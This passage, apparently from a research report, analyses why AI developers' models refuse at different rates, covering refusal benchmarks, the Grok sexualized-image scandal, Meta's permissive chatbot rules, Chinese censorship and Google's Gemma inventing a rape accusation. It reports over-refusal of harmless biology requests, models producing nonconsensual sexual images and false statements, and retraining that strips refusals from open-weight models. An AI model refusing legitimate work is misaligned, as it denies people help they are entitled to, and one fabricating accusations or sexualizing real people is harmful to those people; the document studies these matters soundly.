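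A high refusal rate is also a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes dangerous requests from legitimate research. Kimi refused all of the clearly harmful requests, but it also refused almost everything else. Grok 4.20 refused all of the clearly harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the harmful requests and 3.8% of the harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues prefer to compare refusals of the harmless requests with refusals of the riskiest research requests, and by that measure Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from second place to eighth. But those riskier requests describe legitimate research, so some of those refusals may be over-refusals too.

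### Why the rankings disagree

Mistral tops SpeechMap's list but came sixth of eight in a study by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, whose results The Future of Free Speech announced in *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025). Grok 4 came first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 took the last two places.

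Mistral's low ranking probably has little to do with refusals. The Future of Free Speech named Mistral, xAI and Meta among the developers whose models were most willing to engage with difficult subjects. But the researchers also reviewed the companies' terms of service and transparency reports, so a developer with permissive models could still rank low if those documents were poor. They also tested Mistral Medium 3.1, whereas much of Mistral's later success on SpeechMap came from a newer model, Mistral Large 3.

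Claude's position varies even more. It came third of eight in that ranking, twentieth on SpeechMap and first of six in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), where it scored 80 out of 100. That study is by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism. Between August and October 2025, the ADL held more than 25,000 chats with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Meta to test whether they would recognize and rebut antisemitic and extremist ideas. The chats included survey questions, long conversations, images and documents to summarize.

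ADL gives a model a higher score if it refuses a hateful request and explains why, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. SpeechMap would count the same answer as a denial. ADL also gives credit for rebutting a claim, which a model can do without refusing, so a high ADL score isn't a measure of restrictiveness.

Refusal counts also miss answers that fall between refusing and fully complying. On the riskiest research requests in the biology test, Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 16.2% in full, but Grok refused 81.7% and Gemini only 17%. Refusal rates alone make Google look far more permissive because Gemini usually gave partial help, with warnings and omissions, where Grok declined. Princeton researchers working with The Future of Free Speech found that when they asked for a social media post against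 some position, some models wrote one in favor of it 22% of the time. Such responses effectively turn the user down but aren't counted as refusals.

Moderation also varies with how people access the model. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent the same 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025, through both the public chat sites and the APIs. An AI judge found moderation in 18% of the answers from each site, compared with 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT through the API.

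Those percentages are unreliable. A second AI judge matched the human reviewers only 14% of the time when choosing which ChatGPT answer was more moderated. A separate program that classified each answer individually labeled 82% of the chat-site answers and 58% of the API answers as moderated. Estimates of the amount of moderation varied widely, but the first judge and the program both rated the chat sites as more moderated.

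If fear of embarrassment makes companies' models more cautious, the effect should be strongest on their chat sites, which carry their names. SpeechMap, the Oversight Board and Weidener and colleagues all tested models through APIs or cloud services, so they may have missed some of the caution they would need to measure to test this explanation. Lipphardt and colleagues did find a gap between chat sites and APIs, which could mean that Google and OpenAI were protecting their names. But the companies could also have been protecting children and other vulnerable people, who are more likely to use a chat site than an API. Lipphardt and colleagues tested no small developer, so their results can't show whether the gap grows with firm size.

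### Size against refusals

The table compares 11 developers. The speech column gives SpeechMap's ranking, with the most permissive developer first. The flyer column gives the Oversight Board's refusal rates, first for permissive countries and then for restrictive ones. The biology column gives refusal rates for harmless requests, then for clearly harmful ones. The last column gives The Future of Free Speech's ranking of eight chatbots. The table leaves out ADL's index because it doesn't measure restrictiveness.

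| Developer | Size | Weights | Speech rank | Flyers and limericks refused | Biology requests refused | Rank of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Very large, with search and advertising | Closed | 3 | Gemini 3 Flash 0% / 0%; Gemini 3 Pro 1% / 30% | 3.1 Flash Lite 0% / 45%; 3.1 Pro 4% / 96% | 4 |
| Meta | Very large, with social networks | Open | – | 0% / 30% | 0% / 1% | 5 |
| Amazon | Very large, with retail and cloud | Closed | – | – | 0% / 9% | – |
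| Nvidia | Very large, with chips | Open | 11 | – | 0% / 89% | – |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Closed | 2 | 0% / 0% | 3% / 100% | 1 |
| OpenAI | Very large, almost no other business | Closed | 16 (earlier edition) | GPT-5.2 23% / 24% | GPT-5.4 Mini 4% / 11%; GPT-5.5 58% / 100% | 2 |
| Anthropic | Very large, almost no other business | Closed | 20 | Sonnet 4.5 16% / 59% | 32–77% / 100% | 3 |
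| Alibaba | Large, with retail and cloud | Open | 19 | – | 3% / 48% | 7 or 8 |
| DeepSeek | Much smaller | Open | – | R1 4% / 30%; V3 7% / 35% | 0% / 1–15% | 7 or 8 |
| Mistral | Much smaller | Mostly open | 1 | – | 0% / 1% | 6 |
| Moonshot | Much smaller | Open | 12 | – | 92% / 100% | – |

Refusal rates did not follow company size. Models from Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia refused between 0% and 4% of the harmless biology requests, while the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused far more. This is close to the reverse of the pattern to expect if caution came from having other businesses to protect, because OpenAI and Anthropic have almost none.

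Total company value fits the refusal results a little better, because OpenAI and Anthropic are now worth enough to count as very large firms. But Google is also very large and ranks third for permissiveness on SpeechMap, and xAI, which is part of a company worth about as much as Anthropic, ranks second. Among the small firms, Mistral refused almost nothing in the biology test, while Moonshot refused almost everything.

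Some open-weight models refuse more than closed ones. DeepSeek's and Meta's open models refused about a third of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries, while two closed models, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, refused none. Chinese political censorship probably explains some of DeepSeek's refusals, but not Meta's.

The evidence that firm size matters is strongest for clearly harmful requests. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX refused between 96% and 100% of them, while Mistral's model and both of DeepSeek's refused 15% or less. This is roughly what we would expect from Shavell's argument about bankruptcy. But there are large exceptions. Moonshot is small, and its model refused all the harmful requests. Amazon could pay for a bigger disaster than nearly any other company on the list, and its Nova Pro refused 9%. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 1%, although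 it was an older model that the researchers included only for comparison.

Refusal rates often differ as much between one company's models as between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused all of the harmful requests, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused 11%. Part of that gap may come from the method, since the researchers counted refusals in this test by searching for typical phrases, which misses some polite ones. Still, both models carry OpenAI's name, and the press would presumably be as willing to write about the smaller one. If fear for OpenAI's reputation set the refusal rate, the two models' rates should be much closer.

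The tests contradict the claim that one can tell from a company's size how much its models will refuse, but eleven developers are too few to rule out a modest effect of size. The developers also differ in their customers, home countries and founders' opinions, and any of these differences could hide such an effect. Google, for example, might be even more permissive if it were a startup.

### The same companies over time

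Comparing a company with itself at an earlier stage avoids some of these problems, because its home country stays the same and its founders are often still there.

Google's and Meta's chatbots differed widely in how often they refused questions in early 2024, though both firms were large. For *We Tested AI Censorship*, published in Gizmodo, Zeff and Germain put 20 controversial questions to five chatbots. Google's Gemini refused ten. It would not answer the question "Where is Gaza". ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each refused the same three, on popular porn sites, hotwiring a car and extracting the drug DMT. Grok refused none. Gemini's result fits the idea that large firms are more cautious, but Meta's chatbot refused no more than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still much smaller.

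The test was very small and took place about five weeks after Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Zeff and Germain guessed that the extra caution would fade with the scandal. By 2026, Google was among the more permissive developers on several tests. It rose from seventh place in the first SpeechMap ranking to third in May 2026.

This fits the idea that a company becomes less cautious as its AI business grows relative to its other businesses, but it fits the fading of a scandal equally well. Google may also have changed less than the rankings suggest. Several of Gizmodo's questions required a judgment, such as whether Donald Trump is a fascist, and Gemini 3 Flash was still very reluctant to give political opinions when the Oversight Board tested it two years later.

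OpenAI grew much larger over the same period, and its models refused less on social issues. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. It asks models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics, from gun policy to religion. GPT-5 refused less than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. All the refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, as expected when the task is to copy an encyclopedia. The result is weak evidence of how the models respond to requests for satire or propaganda.

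AI Watchman's more useful finding is that refusals can change suddenly. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse many more passages about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse passages about abortion pills, at about the time that Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing them. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues suggest links to the news but can't confirm them. A company's size doesn't change much in two weeks, so something else must have caused these shifts. Because refusals can change this quickly, a ranking describes models only as they were when tested. The tests from 2026 date from the spring, and developers have released newer models since.

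Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both refused 75% of the 141 biology requests, and Opus 4.7 refused 91%. Nearly all of the increase came from harmless requests, where refusals rose from 33% to 77%. All three versions refused every clearly harmful request, so the change brought no measurable gain in safety on this test. Weidener and colleagues call it a step backwards in telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. If the company's growth had caused the increase, refusals would probably have risen gradually across all three versions. The sudden jump looks more like the result of a single decision about biology, or a mistake in carrying one out.

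The sale of xAI to SpaceX in February 2026 comes closest to an experiment, because it suddenly gave a small company's chatbot a very large owner. If SpaceX had ordered more caution, Grok should have become stricter in every mode. Without reasoning first, Grok 4.20 refused far more of SpeechMap's requests than earlier Grok models did. But with reasoning, it scored 98.2%, slightly above the 98% that Grok 4 scored before the sale.

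## Customers, owners, governments and laws as causes of the differences

Since company size doesn't predict refusal rates, other causes must explain most of the gap between, for example, Google's models and Anthropic's. The most likely are a company's customers, its owners, the governments it answers to and the laws it has to obey. Any of these could make a company more cautious or more permissive than its reputational risk alone would make it.

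### Customers who fear embarrassment

A bank that uses a supplier's model to answer its customers puts its own name on whatever the model writes. If the model insults a customer, the bank gets the complaint and may change supplier. Developers that sell mainly to businesses therefore have reason to be careful, even if the public has never heard of them.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses an economic model to work out how strong this pressure is. One developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves them money but occasionally causes an accident, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a canceled booking. The agency then suffers reputational damage or pays a fine. Tsoy assumes that the developer loses nothing directly, because it doesn't fully control how the agencies use its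 AI model.

The developer moves first, by choosing how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency decides how much more training to do with its own data, and finally how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how expensive accidents are. The agency contributes k training examples and the developer n. The developer's examples count for less because they are less relevant to selling holidays, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A higher β makes accidents fall faster as training increases, but each extra example always helps less than the one before.

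An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it takes customers from its rivals. The agency gains when customers switch, but the industry as a whole does not, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Suppose there are five agencies, β is 1, and their holidays score 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unrelated products) to 1 (identical ones). By Tsoy's formulas, each agency then aims for about 1.9 times the safety level that would maximize total profit. That may still be too little for the public, because the main calculation leaves out the harm accidents do to customers.

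The developer, by contrast, pays for all of its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it has the same bargaining power as the agencies, ρ is one half, and the agencies still do some training themselves. A developer that charges a flat fee then does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. One that charges for each use does about an eighth, because a charge on every sale costs an agency more than it brings the developer.

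The developer's fame and size don't affect this result. The developer makes its model safer only because customers will pay more for a safer one, so a cautious model isn't proof that its developer is worried about its reputation. But Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, which rules out over-refusal. The agencies, for example, want a chatbot that gives correct advice about cancellations, and one that refused to discuss them would be of little use. The analysis also covers only minor accidents, not catastrophes, and Tsoy doesn't test it against data on real companies.

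Differences in customers do not consistently explain how much models refuse. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and its models refuse a lot of contentious speech, which is consistent with the customer explanation. But Mistral also sells mainly to businesses and governments, and it ranks as the most permissive developer on SpeechMap. Amazon sells its Nova models through its cloud service, and Nova Pro refused only 9% of clearly harmful biology requests. Customers are also a poor explanation for Claude's refusals of harmless biology requests, because a drug company that pays for Claude wants those answers.

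Many business customers may want to control a model's restrictions themselves. They can add restrictions to a permissive model, but they can't easily remove ones the developer trained in. That would explain why Lipphardt and colleagues found less moderation through the API than on the public chat sites.

### Subscriptions, advertising and Meta's chatbot rules

Consumer subscriptions should make a developer more permissive, because subscribers pay for answers to their own questions and may cancel if the chatbot keeps refusing. xAI, which sells Grok subscriptions and offers crude modes, fits this pattern well. OpenAI earns much of its money from ChatGPT subscriptions, yet GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the harmless biology requests. Few subscribers design proteins, so OpenAI probably lost little revenue from those refusals.

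Advertising could make a company's chatbot more restrictive or less. Advertisers dislike seeing their brands next to offensive material, which gives a social network a reason to remove it. But a chatbot conversation is private, so advertisers have less to fear from it than from a public post. A company that sells advertising also earns more when people spend longer on its services, so it has a reason to make its chatbot entertaining.

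Meta, which gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, shows how permissive a very large company can be. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could write. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not descriptions of a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a damaging story about a public figure if it added that the story was untrue.

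These permissions came from written rules, not from an accident of training. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages about romantic talk with children were mistakes that contradicted its policies. It removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

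The reputation explanation does not predict Meta's original rules. The company had billions of users, an enormous advertising business and a long history of scandals involving children, and some of the staff who approved the rules were responsible for foreseeing trouble. But the explanation does predict what Meta did once a reporter had the document. Concern for reputation may have little effect on a company until outsiders can see what its models are allowed to do.

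### Owners with strong opinions

Reuters also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through his voting shares, had complained that safety restrictions made the company's chatbots boring. A founder with that much control can accept a risk to the company's reputation that hired managers would avoid. If a model's permissiveness depends on the owners' opinions, it should stay much the same as the company grows and change when somebody else takes charge.

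Anthropic and xAI were founded on very different ideas. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. In 2023 it set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 after complaining that other companies were training their chatbots to be politically correct. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI withdrew the instruction.

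The best evidence that Anthropic acts on its principles is its costly dispute with the US military over how Claude may be used. But it has also relaxed its principles under pressure. In February 2026 it dropped a 2023 promise not to train a more powerful model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, Time reported. If Anthropic had grown more cautious as it became more valuable, it would have had little reason to drop that promise.

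A founder's general outlook doesn't explain every refusal, either. Claude's refusals of harmless biology requests jumped while Anthropic's founders and purpose stayed the same. Grok 4.20 refused every clearly harmful biology request, as the Claude models did, even though Musk objects to political correctness.

The sale of xAI to SpaceX is also a weaker test of the effect of firm size than it first appears, because Musk controlled both companies. If his opinions matter most, Grok should have stayed permissive after the sale, and it did in its reasoning mode.

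### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs. PinkNews' *Ofcom makes ‘urgent contact’ with X over Grok generated child abuse material* (2026) describes how they replied to somebody's picture and asked Grok to "put them in a bikini" or made similar requests. Grok then posted the altered pictures publicly, including some of children.

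The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Just over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

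A campaign group estimated that there were 23,000 images of child sexual abuse by extrapolating from a sample of 20,000 images. The true number could be higher or lower, and not every image the group counted would necessarily meet a legal definition of abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, therefore overstates the certainty of the figure by writing that there were "at least" 23,000.

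xAI had few people to prevent this. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, Vergnolle notes, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. xAI was hardly a small startup by then. It already owned X, and it could have afforded a larger team.

Governments reacted within days. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). California opened an inquiry, and the European Commission opened one later that month. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps remained available.

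X first let only paying subscribers request images in public replies, which critics called "monetizing abuse". On January 14 xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). At least part of the new restriction applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The changes reportedly covered the Grok account on X but not the Grok assistant, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On January 15 people could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear in Britain, France and Belgium.

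*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters later tested Grok and found that it still sexualized pictures of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests from Reuters. All four developers had seen the same scandal and faced laws against such images.

The geographical limit suggests that xAI was trying to avoid legal penalties rather than protect its reputation. X said it was blocking the images where they are illegal, whereas a company worried about its reputation would block them everywhere, because news of a scandal crosses borders. Musk meanwhile called British threats to ban the service an "excuse for censorship" and posted a picture of the prime minister in a bikini. Le Monde reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy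 to raise X's value.

The timing also makes it less likely that SpaceX's reputation was the cause. xAI announced its restrictions in January, before SpaceX bought the company in February. Musk may already have been planning the sale, but pressure from regulators is a simpler explanation.

As of early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had announced a penalty over the images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) remains open. In October, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and set aside the duties that specifically protect children. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, it can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw their services.

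The European investigation is still pending too. X must assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of its three reports so far mentions Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A company has less reason to fear a penalty that may arrive years later or never.

### Governments that punish answers

In China, AI companies have to fear punishment by the state. Rules that took effect on August 15, 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. The internet regulator can fine a company that breaks the rules or shut it down.

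In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations, some in 2023 and others in 2025.

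When asked in Chinese, the model from the startup BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu checked whether the training text could explain the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese text has already been censored, so a model that learned from it might know less about forbidden subjects. If that were the whole explanation, the models should have refused far less often in English. They refused somewhat less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between the two countries' models.

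The researchers also compared the full set of questions with 30 less sensitive ones, on subjects that Chinese people can discuss publicly. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, so the companies' engineering or their customers' tastes can't fully explain the refusals. But even without censorship, a weak model would answer more questions about national leaders and major historical events, because they are better known than most dissidents. Pan and Xu's method also counted short answers containing "I do not know" as refusals. Ignorance probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's refusals, though, because by 2025 its model was among the best in the world.

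ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, and it was the only one whose tested version came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That suggests the rules made a difference, but ChatGLM also came from academic researchers, who may have had other priorities. Pan and Xu don't claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Their results show that a small company can be very restrictive even with little reputation to lose. BaiChuan refused nearly twice as often as Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies. This makes sense if the penalty is closure, because either company would lose its whole business, whatever its size.

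Companies outside China are also politically cautious about their home countries. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures. They looked for refusals and for answers that left out facts most other models mentioned. Both kinds of omission mostly concerned figures who matter to the provider's domestic audience.

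Fear of a government could explain that pattern, but so could fear of offending local customers or influencing an election. Claude doesn't fit the pattern, since it criticized Donald Trump more readily than Xi Jinping in the Oversight Board's tests. The US government has also punished Anthropic for restricting its models too much, so government pressure doesn't always lead to more refusals.

### Laws with size thresholds

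Some AI laws apply only to large developers or to models trained with a lot of computing power. Such laws could make big companies more restrictive even if their managers didn't care about reputation. The table compares the main laws of this kind with two laws relevant to the Grok images.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
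| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety information and report serious incidents; larger firms must also publish and follow a safety framework | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
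| EU Digital Services Act, strictest rules | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks every year | 2023 |
| EU ban on nudification | Companies of any size | Prevent sexual images of real people without their consent, and child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The number of operations measures the model rather than the company, but only well-funded companies can afford 10²⁵ of them. A rich developer that trains only small models does not meet the computing tests, while a startup with one enormous model would meet California's computing test but not its revenue test.

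SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer has to publish how it deals with catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and then do what it published. The law doesn't require its models to refuse any particular request. A broken promise can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The law could discourage a cautious company from putting ambitious promises in writing.

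The original bill for New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The act doesn't apply until January 2027, so it can explain refusals in 2026 only if companies prepared for it early.

The EU's systemic-risk rules are more likely to affect what models refuse, because developers must reduce risks as well as describe them. A company worried about weapons might train its model to refuse more biology requests. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. But the rules give developers little reason to refuse to write a satirical flyer about a mayor, and people most often accuse large companies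 of excessive caution over contentious speech.

The nudification ban, which the EU added to the AI Act in 2026, deals directly with outputs. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that companies can't sell an AI system in the EU without adequate safeguards against making nudified images. The ban has no size threshold, but it may still affect large companies most, because regulators can find a company like Google much more easily than the owner of an obscure website. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began.

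Enforcement is uneven between countries too. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports a complaint by 81 members of the European Parliament that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

A company's other businesses can also expose its chatbot to laws that would otherwise not apply. Ofcom could investigate X because X is a social network, but decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The strictest rules of the Digital Services Act also apply to Grok because of X's large audience. This legal exposure gives a company with many businesses a reason to be careful even if a scandal wouldn't hurt their sales, though it wasn't enough to make xAI careful in December 2025.

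### Which causes can be told apart from size

State censorship is the easiest cause to distinguish from company size. Chinese companies of very different sizes refuse questions that American companies of very different sizes answer. These refusals concentrate on subjects the Chinese government restricts, whereas refusals caused by a general fear of scandal would cover a wider range of subjects.

Musk's influence is also fairly easy to separate from other causes, because he remained in charge while xAI's value and ownership changed. But he is only one owner, and people who describe his opinions already know how Grok behaves, which may bias their descriptions. A stronger test would be a company that changed its leader while its size and customers stayed the same, but none of the main AI developers has clearly met those conditions yet.

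Claude's refusals are harder to explain. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, was founded with a commitment to safety and has become enormously valuable, and each of these could make Claude refuse more. Mistral and Amazon also sell to businesses, but their models refused far less, which weakens the case that business customers are the main cause. Google's example weakens the case for company value. Anthropic's commitment to safety is therefore the most plausible of the three explanations, at least for dangerous subjects, but no other large developer has a similar enough history for a proper comparison.

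The effects of laws with revenue thresholds are the hardest to separate from the effects of firm size, because lawmakers deliberately tied these laws to size. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below California's $500 million revenue threshold, but too few developers are close to it for a reliable result. They could also look for a jump in refusals when a law takes effect. That would require sending the same models the same requests before and after that date, and checking that the company hadn't changed its filters for another reason.

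## Who answers for an open-weight model after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over it. The developer may also escape some of the blame for what the model does, because other people run the copies. If so, a large company could publish a permissive model at little risk to its reputation while keeping its own chatbot strict.

### What changes on release day

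A company that runs an AI model itself can filter requests, watch for abuse and correct a fault overnight for every user. If it uploads the model's weights to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, people can download them and run the model on computers the company can't see. The company can't filter those people's requests or cut off their access. If it later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can also delete the file from Hugging Face, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

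Other people can also retrain the model. This costs far less than making a new one, and it can weaken or remove the refusals that the developer trained in. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could do this, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. Some people retrain models for better reasons. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship.

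After someone retrains an open-weight model, a hosting company may run the altered version for a fee, and an app maker may build it into a product. Suppose a toy shop's chatbot runs on such a model and swears at a child. The developer, the retrainer, the host and the shop all contributed, but the parents know only the shop. A reporter might trace the model back to its developer, especially if the developer is famous. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an old version of Meta's Llama. Meta replied that its rules prohibited this use, but it had no way to take the model back.

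European rules seldom shift the developer's duties onto the person who alters a model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who retrains a general-purpose model counts as its provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most retraining uses far less.

Sharing the blame changes the earlier cost comparison, in which a filter saved an incumbent $100 million a year and cost it $10 million in lost users. The filter isn't part of the released weights, so this example assumes the developer trains the model to refuse instead. It also assumes that this training prevents only half as many scandals, because some people remove it, and that each scandal costs the developer half as much, because others share the blame. The incumbent now saves $25 million a year, still more than the $10 million it loses. The startup's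 saving falls from $1 million to $250,000, so it still does nothing. If reporters trace scandals only to famous developers, the incumbent saves $50 million and the startup saves nothing, so openness would make size matter more.

### Google withdraws Gemma from its own website

Marsha Blackburn (2025), a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive on October 30 about Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had invented an accusation from a 1987 state senate campaign and supplied fake links to news articles. Her campaign was in 1998, and nobody had made such an accusation. She gave Google a week to explain the failure and describe the filters that should have prevented it, and told the company to shut Gemma down until it could control the model.

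Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it in a browser. Developers could still use the model through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) reported Google's response. Karan Bhatia of Google told Blackburn that small open models like Gemma were tools for developers to customize and "not designed to be factual assistants". He added that Gemma made similar errors about people of any political view.

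Blackburn wrote back on November 21 that the withdrawal had done nothing about copies already running in hundreds of other products, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She was right about that, but she also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. That number is probably too high, because Google counts downloads, and one person or program can download the model many times.

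Blame clearly reached Google, but this was an easy case. The model was unaltered, carried Google's name and ran on Google's own website, so nobody had to trace the blame through a retrainer, a host and an app. Google responded by closing the outlet ordinary people were most likely to use, which protected its name without restricting developers much.

Blackburn's best argument was that Gemini, Google's main chatbot model, did not make the false accusation when asked the same question. She concluded that Google already had safeguards and knowingly released Gemma without them. Google may take more care with Gemini because more people associate Gemini with the company. But Gemma models are much smaller, so they store fewer facts and are more likely to make things up. The original fault was a false statement, as with Bard's telescope mistake, although a model trained to refuse questions about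 crimes by named people would have avoided it.

Google continued to support open models after the episode. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 and made the two largest versions available in AI Studio, The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) reported. It also switched to Apache 2.0, a standard license without the rules against harmful uses that came with earlier versions. VentureBeat reported that Google's earlier custom terms had pushed many business customers towards Mistral or Alibaba's Qwen. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement promised users "complete control" over their models. By then people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants, according to Google's open-source team in *Gemma 4* (2026). Google gave up what little legal control it had five months after the scandal, which suggests that the scandal hadn't hurt it much.

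Court rulings may yet make releasing an open-weight model riskier for its developer. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI allegedly made about him in 2025, including invented criminal convictions. In July 2026, the judge let the case go ahead without deciding whether Google was liable (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The opinion groups Bard, Gemini and Gemma together as "Google AI" and doesn't separate Google's own services from copies that other people run.

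That difference could matter later. Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility that they were. He relies partly on warnings he sent before the statements appeared. This argument is strongest against a service that Google can still correct, because Google might know about a fault in a downloaded copy and be unable to fix it.

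### OpenAI tests a model it cannot recall

OpenAI went years without publishing the weights of a language model after GPT-2 in 2019. In early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a remark recorded by Willison that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about this. He also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed.

In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's new open model for more safety tests, a few days before it was due. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he said, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. His colleague Aidan Clark made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025): "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on August 5, less than a month after announcing the delay.

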